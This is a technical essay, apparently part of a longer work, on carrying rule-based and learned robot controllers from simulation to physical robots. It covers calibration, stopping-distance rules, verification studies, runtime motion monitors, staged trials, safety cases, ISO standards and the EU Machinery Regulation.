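Some facts don't have to come from a camera. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, a proposal from the engineering company Bosch, store every fact with its source and a confidence. Their example is a robot that drives a screw into a threaded hole:

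```
fact                          source          confidence
screw 12 is a screw           camera model    0.93
screw 12 has thread size M3   camera model    0.70
hole A has thread size M3     design file     1.00
hole A is in aluminium        stored record   1.00
```

M3 is a standard thread 3 mm across. A planning program looks up the torque limit for an M3 hole in this aluminium and gets 0.6 newton-metres. The limit depends only on stored data, so a bad camera image can't change it. The rule "tighten only if the threads match" does depend on the camera, because the robot uses the camera to identify the screw it picked up.

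The planner can refuse to act on facts with low confidence, but the proposal sets no threshold. In the example, the check for whether the screw and hole are compatible returns "true", although it relies on a fact with a confidence of 0.70. A second check reduces this risk. If the torque rises too quickly as the screw turns, the robot stops tightening, backs the screw out, realigns it and tries again.

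A confidence of 1.00 means the system treats the record as certain, but the design file would still list an M3 hole if someone loaded the wrong part. The example illustrates a design with no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such a system would catch a mismatched screw. Keeping the sources would still help after a failure, because an engineer could trace a stripped thread to either the camera or the design file.

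### Choosing a threshold

A confidence of 0.70 is useful only if about 70% of the facts with that score are true. Calibration checks this and corrects the scores. For the corridor robot, an engineer records scenes in the building that the network never trained on, and people label whether a person was ahead. The numbers might look like this:

```
network's score   scenes   with a person   actual share
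about 0.9            200        140             70%
about 0.5            300         60             20%
about 0.05         1,000         20              2%
```

The robot then uses the shares in the last column as its probabilities. Calibration also exposes a swapped predicate, because people label what is there as well as whether the robot should stop.

The threshold should depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose the engineer assigns these costs, where 10 stands for the ten seconds lost in a needless stop:

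| Action | Person ahead | Nobody ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 50 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 |

If p is the probability that a person is present, the average loss is 1,000p for driving on and 10(1 − p) for stopping. If these were the only two actions, the robot should stop when p is above about 1%. Slowing down has an average loss of 50p + (1 − p), which is the lowest of the three when p is between about 0.1% and 15%. In a scene with a score of 0.05, p is 2% and the average losses are 20 for driving on, 9.8 for stopping and about 2 for slowing down, so the robot should slow down and look again. With a cut-off at a score of 0.5, it would have driven on at full speed.

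The robot can drive on only if p is below about 0.1%, and showing this takes a lot of data. Even if none of 3,000 scenes with very low scores contained a person, the true share could still be about 0.1%. If no range of scores meets this standard, the robot will drive slowly everywhere, and a better sensor would help more than a better threshold. The weight given to each outcome is also a judgement. Where a safety standard fixes a stopping distance, the robot must keep to it, however much time an exception would save.

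Repeated readings from one sensor add less safety than independent readings would. If a camera network misses 10% of people in a single image, three independent images would all miss the same person only 0.1% of the time. But three images taken within 0.15 s are nearly identical, so all of them may miss a person in dark clothes against a dark door. A laser scanner usually fails for different reasons, so it is a better check on the camera than another image.

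When a robot is unsure whether a predicate is true, the cautious assumption depends on the rule. Under "don't open the gripper while holding a cup", it should assume that it is holding one, but under "carry the cup to the table once you are holding it", it should assume that it isn't. "Holding a cup" therefore needs a low probability threshold in the first rule and a high one in the second, so the software has to pass on the probability instead of a single true or false.

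## Moving rules from simulation to a physical robot

The form of a rule often carries over from a simulator to a physical robot. For example, the corridor robot should stop for people in both, and the same formula gives its stopping distance. But the numbers in the formula usually change, and a proof that relied on the old numbers doesn't apply to the physical robot. Engineers therefore have to measure the robot, put the results into the rule, and keep checking that the measurements still hold.

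### The stopping rule with measured numbers

In simulation, the corridor robot reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose tests on the physical robot give a reaction time of 0.25 s, braking of 1.0 m/s² and distance readings that can be 0.05 m too long. With e for the sensor error, the robot driving at 1 m/s needs

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e = 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.80 m

| Distance at 1 m/s | Simulation | Physical robot |
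|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.25 m |
| Braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| Sensor error | 0 | 0.05 m |
| Needed if the person stands still | 0.35 m | 0.80 m |
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s while the robot stops | 0.96 m | 2.00 m |
| Needed if the person walks towards the robot | 1.31 m | 2.80 m |

Most of the added distance comes from the person walking while the robot stops, which now takes 1.25 s instead of 0.6 s. The 1.5 m threshold was 0.19 m longer than necessary in simulation and is now 1.30 m too short. The engineer can raise it or slow the robot down. At 0.5 m/s the robot stops in 0.75 s and the required distance is 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.50 m, so the old threshold would be just long enough, with no margin for an outstretched arm.

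A proof carries over to a physical robot more easily if it uses variables instead of measured values. If the brakes act at once and the person stands still, the condition d ≥ 0.35 + v²/(2a) is an invariant for any deceleration a that the brakes can always deliver. The engineer can keep that proof and only needs new evidence that the robot's brakes can always deliver the chosen a. A network verifier usually works with specific numbers, so the engineer has to run it again after measuring the robot.

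### Delay and computing time

In many simulators a command takes effect immediately. On a robot, the scanner's sweep, the controller's computation and the motors' response all take time. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) worked with a small racing car that reaches about 2.4 m/s. Their model assumes ten laser scans a second, so the car can travel about 24 cm between scans.

Large networks also add delay. For their tests on a physical arm, Pan and colleagues report computing times of 281 ms for ENAP, which combines a state machine with a small network, and 6,841 ms for the vision-language-action model π0.5. At 1 m/s, the corridor robot would travel nearly 7 m while waiting 6.8 s for a command. Large models often output several movements at once so the robot can keep moving during the wait, but it may then be acting on an old image. The safety filter should therefore run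 separately, so it can check every laser reading while the network is computing.

### Sensor faults and a controller with a proof

An extracted rule may need a quantity that only the simulator can supply. Wang and colleagues, who fitted trees to single neurons, point out that a deployed robot may not have access to the true state their trees use. Even when a sensor does measure the right quantity, its errors may follow a pattern that the simulator lacks. (A detector can also give a predicate the wrong value, as with the person in the grey coat.)

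Ivanov and colleagues tested whether a proof would still hold despite such errors. Their one-tenth-scale race car had to drive along a hallway and around a right-angled corner at constant throttle. They trained 12 small networks to compute a steering angle from 21 laser distances. The full scan has 1,081 distances, far more than the verifier could handle. People wrote the equations for the car and the walls, and the networks contained no symbolic rules.

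For each network, the verifier tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. It succeeded for seven networks. The verifier ran out of time on four others and crashed on one, so those five may still be safe.

Each network then drove the physical car ten times in each of two hallways with the same dimensions as the model. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The researchers had covered most of the reflective surfaces in one hallway and left them bare in the other. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later study of the same car, describes how rays that reflect off surfaces such as metal look like gaps in the walls.

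| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces bare |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that having a proof is correlated with safe driving when the hallway matches the model. But networks without a proof did just as well there, so the proof did not help identify the safer ones. In the hallway with bare surfaces, one network with a proof completed none of its ten runs and another completed two. The model did not include missing rays, so the proof did not cover the conditions in that hallway.

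The training method made a much larger difference. DDPG and TD3 are both reinforcement learning methods, but TD3 trains more stably because it uses two networks instead of one to estimate the value of actions. The verification results had also hinted at the trouble with the DDPG networks. The verifier divides the starting strip into slices, and the two DDPG networks that it proved safe needed slices of 0.2 cm, while 0.5 cm was enough for the TD3 networks. Needing thinner slices suggests that a network's steering is more sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

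The researchers then removed five rays near the corner in the simulator and ran four of the networks again:

| Network | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe on the car, surfaces bare |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The percentages don't match, but the simulator now distinguishes the fragile networks from the robust ones. This is a strong reason to copy recorded sensor faults into the simulator before trusting its results. Training a network to cope with the faults was harder, and it failed with both DDPG and TD3.

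A polished lift door could likewise look like open space to the corridor robot. The engineer could make the robot slow down whenever several neighbouring rays return nothing, but it would then also slow down in long, empty corridors, where nothing is within range to reflect the rays.

### Friction, wear and the repair of constants

Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, studied a soccer robot that runs on a hand-written state machine, with states such as intercepting the ball and kicking it. The actions within each state worked, but the robot often changed state at the wrong moment, because the right moment depends on factors such as the friction between the ball and the carpet. The team tuned the constants until the robot played well in simulation. On the real field, it scored in 24% of 90 attempts, five from each of 18 ball positions.

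Their repair method, SRTR, needs only a few corrections from a person. The engineer looks through the robot's log for a moment when the machine was in the wrong state and enters the right one. A program puts the sensor values from that moment into the transition rule, which leaves the constants as the only unknowns. A solver then chooses the changes δ_j to the constants that

minimize Σ|δ_j| + H · (number of corrections not satisfied)

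The number H determines how much an unsatisfied correction counts. The solver may have to leave some corrections unsatisfied because people's corrections can contradict each other. In the paper's example, the robot should have kicked, but the rule required half of a distance constant to be more than 40, and the constant was exactly 80. The solver raised the constant to 80.5.

| Version of the soccer robot | Success in 90 physical attempts |
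|---|---|
| Constants from simulation | 24% |
| After three corrections | 73% |
| After two more corrections | 85% |
| The team's more complex robot from the RoboCup 2017 competition | 75% |

The corrections came from logs of the same 18 ball positions used in the physical test, so that test doesn't show how well the new constants work elsewhere. Evidence for that comes from a simulated test of 57,600 scenarios, in which two corrections raised success from 42% to 89%. An expert who adjusted the constants by hand for half an hour reached only 44%. The advantage over the competition robot is weaker evidence because it amounts to about nine goals, which could be luck, and the competition version has extra states for situations that the test left out.

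In another simulated comparison, SRTR took 10 ms to find constants that worked as well as those from an exhaustive search, which used 1,300 hours of processor time. It can't repair every constant, because the solver doesn't handle functions such as the sine of an unknown angle. It also can't add a missing state. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020) applies the method to autonomous driving as well as soccer.

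For a safety rule, the smallest change is the wrong goal. Suppose the corridor robot still has its 0.35 m threshold, and the engineer marks two moments, at 0.62 m and 0.71 m from a standing person, when it should already have been braking. The solver would raise the threshold to just above 0.71 m, but the robot needs 0.80 m. It is better to refit the formula itself. If the robot travels 0.25 m when stopping from 0.5 m/s and 0.75 m when stopping from 1 m/s, then

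```
0.5 t + 0.125/a = 0.25
1.0 t + 0.500/a = 0.75      so t = 0.25 s and a = 1.0 m/s²
```

These values also give the stopping distance at other speeds. In practice, the engineer would record many stops and use the longest delay and weakest braking, because a rule based on the average would fail about half the time.

Wear slowly changes the same constants, so the engineer has to repeat the measurements. Abrupt switching, as in Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree, can speed up the wear.

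### People in the way

Unlike simulated pedestrians, which follow a program, real ones hesitate, step aside or stop to look at the robot. A cautious controller may then keep the robot still, which roboticists call freezing. Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *MSVIPER* by editing an extracted decision tree.

Their method extends VIPER by recording the teacher network in several simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty instead of one. For avoiding obstacles, this gave a tree of 411 nodes that earned a reward of 0.30 per time step in simulation, about the same as the network's 0.29. Recordings from a single scenario gave a tree of 2,651 nodes that earned 0.23. The method did much worse at finding and following a person in a warehouse, where the tree earned 0.19 and the network 0.46.

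Roth and colleagues then used their trees to drive two wheeled robots, a Jackal and a Turtlebot, in laboratories with furniture and moving people. To reduce freezing, a program found the endpoints of the tree where the robot stops even though its map shows only stationary obstacles nearby, and changed the command there from "stop" to "turn". Other edits lowered the speed at endpoints where the robot swung from side to side. The researchers report up to 95% less freezing and oscillation without retraining. Similar edits for outdoor robots on rough ground reduced vibration and oscillation by up to 17%. Both figures are best cases, so typical improvements may be smaller.

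The same edit could be dangerous on the corridor robot, because a person standing still looks like a stationary obstacle, and a long robot turning on the spot can hit them with a corner. The engineer should exempt every endpoint the robot can reach with a person nearby, and rerun the tree's safety checks after each edit.

### Contact, and trials on robot arms

Contact is hard to simulate because small errors in shape or friction can determine whether a part slides in or jams. In Pan and colleagues' Lego task, the arm had no force sensor, so camera images were its only source of information about the fit between two bricks. The task's success rates are a little hard to compare with others because a brick that rested on top without locking counted as half a success.

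*NS-VLA* (2026) gets its symbols from the instruction. A parser divides a command such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into picking, placing and closing. The program keeps track of the current stage and passes only that part of the instruction to a vision-language-action model called VLA-Adapter. The program moves to the next stage when the conditions for that stage appear to hold. For the physical test, the researchers ran ten tasks ten times each on a myCobot arm, with and without the symbolic part.

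| Test | VLA-Adapter alone | NS-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 71% | 77% |
| Simulated tasks with changed lighting, cameras, wording and so on | 45% | 52% |
| Physical arm, picking (30 trials) | 53% | 73% |
| Physical arm, moving (30 trials) | 40% | 60% |
| Physical arm, placing (40 trials) | 30% | 50% |
| Physical arm, all 100 trials | 40% | 60% |

Both versions did worse on the arm than on the standard simulated tasks, though the tasks were different. A gap of 20 successes in 100 trials would be unusual if the two versions were equally good, but results also vary by chance between training runs. On a set of long simulated tasks, VLA-Adapter averaged 29.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. If the arm test used one trained copy of each version, a poor training run for VLA-Adapter could explain part of the gap. VLA-Adapter is also a small model, so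 the result may not hold for the largest models.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to choose a robot's next skill, such as "open microwave", from predicates such as "bread inside microwave". A language model proposed the predicates and people reviewed them. A vision-language model then labelled the training images, and a smaller network learned to estimate the predicates from camera images.

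The table shows how much of each real-robot episode a method completed before first choosing differently from an expert. All three methods had information about the previous step.

| Task | Vision-language model | Weighted sum of the predicates | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Preparing iced cola and storing milk | 20% | 87% | 95% |
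| Brewing coffee by hand | 5% | 18% | 37% |

Good predicates account for most of the improvement on the first three tasks, since a weighted sum of them did far better than the vision-language model on two of the three. The tree helped most on the coffee task, though its score there varied by about 17 points between training runs. The scores measure the choice of skill, not whether the robot carried it out successfully. They also count a sensible choice as an error if it departs from the expert's order.

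A small error in perception can make a correct rule fail, as one of the tree's mistakes shows. The bread was already in the microwave, but the network gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578. The tree therefore chose to open the microwave instead of closing it. Changing that one value to 1 corrected the choice.

Published results for many recent neuro-symbolic systems come only from simulation. *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Bhatt and Li, October 2026) uses a driving simulator to evaluate cars that exchange short messages about hidden traffic. Ali, Saglain and colleagues (2025) moved markers around a simulated plane in *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks*. Acero and Li's four-legged robot was also simulated.

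### The cost of a failed trial

Physical trials are slow, and a failed one can break the robot or hurt someone. Holtz and colleagues ran 300,000 simulated trials to measure how the number of corrections affects success, but only 90 physical trials for each version of their robot. Engineers therefore have to prepare the controller in simulation, even though they can't describe the physical robot exactly.

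One method, called domain randomization, is to have the simulator draw new values for the robot's properties at random at the start of each training run. For the corridor robot, these might be a reaction time between 0.1 and 0.4 s, braking between 0.5 and 2 m/s², and a sensor error of up to 0.1 m. A network that works across these ranges is more likely to work on the physical robot, whose values probably lie within them.

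Wide ranges make the robot cautious. With the worst values in these ranges, it needs 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, even for a person standing still. If the network can't infer the current braking from its inputs, it must always allow for the worst braking. Variation also helps only with problems the simulator includes. Ivanov and colleagues' first simulator had no missing rays, so varying the friction would not have prepared the networks for them.

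### Widening the model to fit the recordings

A safety proof applies to the robot only if the model includes everything the robot may do. Reachset conformance tests this by checking that, for every recorded run, the model's reachable set contains the measured state at every moment. If every real run stays inside the reachable set, and that set contains no unsafe state, the real runs are safe.

Suppose the engineer's model allows a reaction time of 0.15 to 0.25 s and braking of 1.0 to 1.4 m/s². From 1 m/s, it predicts stopping distances between 0.51 and 0.75 m. The engineer records 200 stops, and in one the robot travels 0.82 m. The model fails the test, so the engineer widens it. Lowering the weakest braking to 0.87 m/s² raises the longest predicted distance to just under 0.83 m, which covers the 0.82 m stop. The stopping rule now requires slightly more than 0.87 m instead of 0.80 m.

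A model that allows too much variation makes the safety filter stop the robot needlessly, so a program can search for the smallest widening that covers all the recordings. The program has to compare each stop with the model from start to finish, because a robot can brake late and hard and still stop at the predicted distance. The engineer then repeats the proof with the wider model. If the proof fails, the robot has to drive more slowly or be fitted with better brakes.

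The recordings limit what the test can establish. If another 200 stops all fit the widened model, up to about 1.5% of future stops could still fall outside it, even under the same conditions. The model may also be wrong for every wet floor in the building if nobody recorded a stop on one.

### Monitors for a robot that leaves its model

A monitor can check the model's assumptions while the robot runs. ModelPlex, which can produce a formula for checking commands, can also produce one for checking motion. The formula takes two successive sets of measurements and tests whether the model allows the change between them. For the corridor robot, once the brakes have begun to act:

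```
new speed <= old speed - 0.87 × elapsed time
```

Over one step of 0.05 s, the speed should fall by at least 0.04 m/s, which noise in the wheel sensors could hide. A check over 0.25 s is more reliable because the speed should fall by at least 0.22 m/s. If it falls by only 0.12 m/s, the floor is probably slippery. The monitor also needs a measurement that doesn't come from the wheels, because if they lock and slide, their sensors show zero speed while the laser shows the robot still approaching the wall. A similar check on the distance to a person would reveal someone running faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

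By the time a monitor detects weak braking, the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and the proof no longer covers that stop. The alarm is useful for the next stop, because the robot can lower its speed limit until someone has checked the floor and the brakes. A short test stop in an empty corridor at the start of each shift would reveal the problem before a person depends on the brakes.

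The monitor is software too, and a programmer who copies the formula by hand may introduce an error. VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018, automatically generates the monitoring program from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. Machine-checked proofs connect the model to the final machine code. The program calculates with ranges instead of single rounded numbers, so rounding can't turn a failed check into a passed one. If the main controller's command fails the check, the program uses a fallback that has been proved safe. If the robot's motion fails the check, the fallback is still the best available response, but its safety is no longer guaranteed, because the proof assumed that the model was right.

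### From recordings to full speed

Engineers should test new rules on recordings of people before testing them around real people. They can introduce a controller in four stages and write down beforehand what would halt each one. Without written limits, a team may be tempted to explain away a failure after weeks of work.

| Stage | What the new controller does | What should halt the stage |
|---|---|---|
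| Replay | Computes commands from recorded sensor data while the robot stands still | It fails to brake in any scene where a person is inside the required distance |
| Silent running | Computes commands from live data while the old controller drives | It would have driven on where the robot had to stop for someone, or its commands arrive later than the model allows |
| Low speed | Drives at up to 0.3 m/s while someone holds a stop button | The person has to press the button to prevent contact, a stop is longer than the model predicts, or a monitor raises an alarm |
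| Wider limits | Drives faster and in more parts of the building | Any fault from the earlier stages, or a change to the floor, load, brakes or software |

Replay takes little effort, so it should include every difficult scene the team has recorded, such as scans with missing rays and people in dark clothes. But it can't show where the new controller's own commands would take the robot. Jia's student network, for instance, matched its teacher on recorded movements but failed every task when it controlled the arm.

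Silent running has the same limitation, because the old controller still decides where the robot goes. But it runs on the robot's computer alongside all its other programs, so it reveals delays that a replay on an office computer would miss. The engineer should look at each disagreement between the two controllers individually, since the old one may be wrong.

The low-speed stage should begin with padded dummies. At 0.3 m/s the robot needs less than 0.2 m to stop for a person standing still, including the sensor error. Low speed also gives the person with the button time to intervene. If they take a second to react, the robot covers 0.3 m before it receives the signal, compared with 1 m at top speed. The button becomes less useful as the limits widen, and by then the stopping rule and the safety filter must work without it.

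The engineer should raise one limit at a time, for example the speed limit from 0.3 to 0.5 m/s and later to 0.7 m/s, and first measure stops at each new speed in an empty corridor. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a small error in it at 0.3 m/s can be about eleven times as large at 1 m/s. Even after 300 approaches without a violation, the true violation rate could be about 1%, which would mean a violation every few days in a busy building.

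After a halt, the robot goes back to the earliest stage that the change could affect. If it has a new camera network, it goes back to replay, because the network may give the predicates different values. If the cleaners change the floor polish, the recorded scenes are still valid but the braking measurements may not be, so the robot returns to low speed until a new set of stops fits the model.

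## Which safety guarantees a deployed robot needs

Once the corridor robot has passed its trials, its makers have to convince an assessor or the building's owner that it can run without someone holding a stop button. They do this with a safety argument, or safety case, which divides the claim "this robot is acceptably safe in this building" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A guarantee usually supports only one of these claims, so the argument must also list what each guarantee assumes.

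### Five claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are the right ones | A hazard list, distances from safety standards, incident records, a solver's search for cases where the robot obeys the rules and still hits someone | Nobody has missed a hazard or an exception |
| The robot reliably detects what the rules refer to | Labelled scenes from the building, calibrated scores, a second sensor that fails for different reasons | People, clothing and lighting will resemble the recordings |
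| The controller or its filter obeys the rules | A proof about the software that runs on the robot, or a filter that checks every command | The robot runs the version that someone checked, and runs it on time |
| The model covers the machine | Recorded stops that all fit the model, and monitors that compare the robot's motion with it | Floor, load and brakes stay within the measured range between checks |
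| Something safe happens when any of this fails | Tests in which engineers unplug a sensor, freeze the computer or cut the power | The fault doesn't also disable the fallback |

If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A perfect proof of the third claim would lower that maximum only to 20%, so after a certain point the engineer gains more from recording another hundred stops than from improving the proof.

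Extracted rules help with the first claim because a reviewer can spot a 0.9 m threshold in a tree. They support the third claim only if the robot runs them or someone has proved that they match the network exactly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that governance standards mostly check whether a company has risk-management processes rather than whether its system decides correctly. They argue that symbolic parts let auditors prove properties, trace decisions and correct single faults. They don't accept an approximate explanation as a trace of what the network did.

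### What failure-free hours can show

Testing the finished robot covers all five claims at once, so it is tempting to rely on testing alone. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

This probability equals 0.05 when λn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a run of n hours without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 100 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

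| Hours without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 hours | About a day |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 hours | 6 months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million hours | 15 years |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in ten million hours | 150 years |

A single failure during testing raises the time needed to show a failure rate below one per million hours from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. The calculation also assumes that test hours resemble working hours, that someone notices every dangerous failure, and that the software never changes. If the makers update the software every month, each version collects only about 16,700 hours, enough to show a rate below one per 5,600 hours.

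These rates are far beyond the success rates that robotics papers report. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99% of the time.

Engineers can reduce testing hours by staging the dangerous moments. Suppose people step out in front of the corridor robot about once in 1,000 working hours. After 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, the upper bound is one failure in 1,000 encounters, or one in a million working hours. A team could run those encounters in a few weeks with padded dummies. But the result applies only to this hazard, and it depends on how closely the staged encounters resemble real ones and how accurately the team has estimated the frequency of real ones. Simulated encounters take even less time, but it is harder to make them resemble real ones.

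### A small safety function with its own certificate

Most robots that work near people therefore have a separate safety function, a simple system with one protective job. On the corridor robot, it could be a safety-rated laser scanner wired to the brakes. The scanner stops the robot when anything enters a zone ahead, even if the robot's camera network misclassifies a person as a pillar.

The measured stopping rule requires a zone 2.80 m long at 1 m/s or 1.50 m long at 0.5 m/s, and the robot will also stop for every bin and trolley inside it. A scanner mounted near the floor may miss an outstretched arm or the edge of a table, so the function's certificate doesn't cover every hazard.

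ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures is at least one per ten million hours but below one per million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when needed, but it can hurt someone only if a person is in the way at that moment.

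The designer chooses the level by asking how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The corridor robot could injure someone seriously and shares its space with people all day. Most people could step aside, so it needs level d.

Manufacturers can support such a claim without three million hours of testing because they have failure records for relays, processors and other standard parts. They can also build the function twice. Suppose each of two channels can stop the robot alone, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test finds a failed channel within 24 hours. Suppose also that 2% of failures, such as overheating, disable both channels together:

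```
separate failures within 24 h   0.00001 × 0.00001 × 24   = 0.0000000024 per hour
shared failures                 0.02 × 0.00001           = 0.0000002    per hour
```

The total is about one dangerous failure in five million hours, which is level d. The standard's own method uses tables and also rates the self-tests. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from causes that make both channels fail together, so a third identical channel would hardly reduce it.

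This arithmetic doesn't work for a neural network, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image every time. For ordinary software, ISO 13849 relies on a controlled process in which people specify, review and test the code. Reviewers can't check a network's weights against a specification, but they could check a decision tree with only a few tests. That is the strongest practical reason to run extracted rules on the robot, although the designer could also write such a tree by hand.

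### Standards for robots and for AI

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, applies its requirements to safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops. A learned controller can determine an arm's movements as long as those functions keep the arm within its limits, and the requirements are no looser when the controller's rules are readable.

Humanoids have no settled safety standard. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October 2026 that rules for humanoids working without fences were far from ready, although such robots might be at work within 18 months. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes a new international standard that tests walking robots on stairs,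 slopes and obstacles. It measures how well they walk, so passing it doesn't show that a robot won't fall on someone.

The main document for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The corridor robot's scanner belongs to the second group. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI technology that existing functional-safety standards can handle from technology that needs additional methods. Existing standards might be enough for a small extracted tree, but only if the robot runs the tree itself.

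TR 5469 is voluntary guidance, according to Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, keeps the same scope, according to the British standards body BSI. The ISO/IEC committee closed comments on the draft of the successor's third part, which contains worked examples, in April 2026.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its requirements for a learned controller depend on whether the controller performs a safety function. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". If such a system is built into a larger machine, the assessment covers only that system.

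The corridor robot's network probably doesn't need this assessment if it chooses speeds and routes while a conventional scanner stops the robot for people. A camera network that decides when to brake for people probably does. The scanner is in another listed category, devices that detect people, and its manufacturer can often assess it without a third party by following an approved standard.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek, a testing company, interprets the term in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* to include trained models whose parameters no longer change. A court might disagree, but if Intertek is right, even a frozen decision tree extracted from a network might need the assessment when it performs a safety function. The regulation has no easier procedure for extracted rules.

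It does set several requirements for self-evolving control systems. They must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The machine must record data about its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. Where relevant, it must also tell its operators clearly what it is going to do and why. Extracted rules could help with that explanation, but it would be false unless the rules closely matched the controller.

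The EU's AI Act was going to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that will move them into the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect, and the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer cover machinery directly |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
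| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements apply to its listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to high-risk AI in other regulated products, and matching requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the aim is to reorganize the obligations without removing them, but the result depends on what the European Commission writes into the new requirements. Until those requirements are written, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

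Trade unions object to the delay. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a colleague and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record should fill part of this gap. But manufacturers must keep it only for national authorities to check compliance, so the driver and the safety representative might never see it. The unions' concern about missing rules on training data and quality management is harder to answer before 2028.

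The amendment also gives symbolic AI its own code on a list that assessment bodies use to state which technologies they can assess. The code affects who may examine a system but doesn't relax the requirements.

### When stopping is dangerous

The corridor robot can usually brake and wait. For other robots, and sometimes for this one, cutting the power creates a new hazard:

| Situation | If the motors lose power | A safer response | What has to keep working |
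|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot in a fire exit | It blocks the way out | Move slowly to a clear spot | Sensors, motors and battery |
| Arm holding a raised load | The arm or the load may drop | Hold still with mechanical brakes, then lower the load | Brakes and gripper |
| Arm pressing someone against a wall | The brakes keep the person trapped | Back away, or let people push the arm aside | Motors or a manual release |
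| Standing humanoid | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Sit or kneel, then cut the power | Leg motors, balance control and battery |

Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid described by Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, can move out of the way, stand still or sit down when its sensors detect a person. If sitting took three seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 4.8 m before the robot was down, so it would have to start much earlier than a robot that only has to brake. If a leg motor has failed, the robot may fall when it tries to sit. The designer needs a response for each kind of fault, including faults in the parts that the usual response depends on.

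The Machinery Regulation allows for some of this. It normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors after a stop, but it permits a stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine doesn't need an emergency stop device if the device wouldn't reduce the risk. Objects the machine holds must not fall. An emergency stop is only a backup, so a manufacturer can't use it as a substitute for other protection.

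Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends approving in advance a way to exit every action, then testing these exits by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. This would probably catch the corridor robot stopping halfway through a lift door, which a test of planned stops in an empty corridor would miss. The test should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, since the distance the robot travels during that delay is part of its stopping distance.

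### What a change does to the evidence

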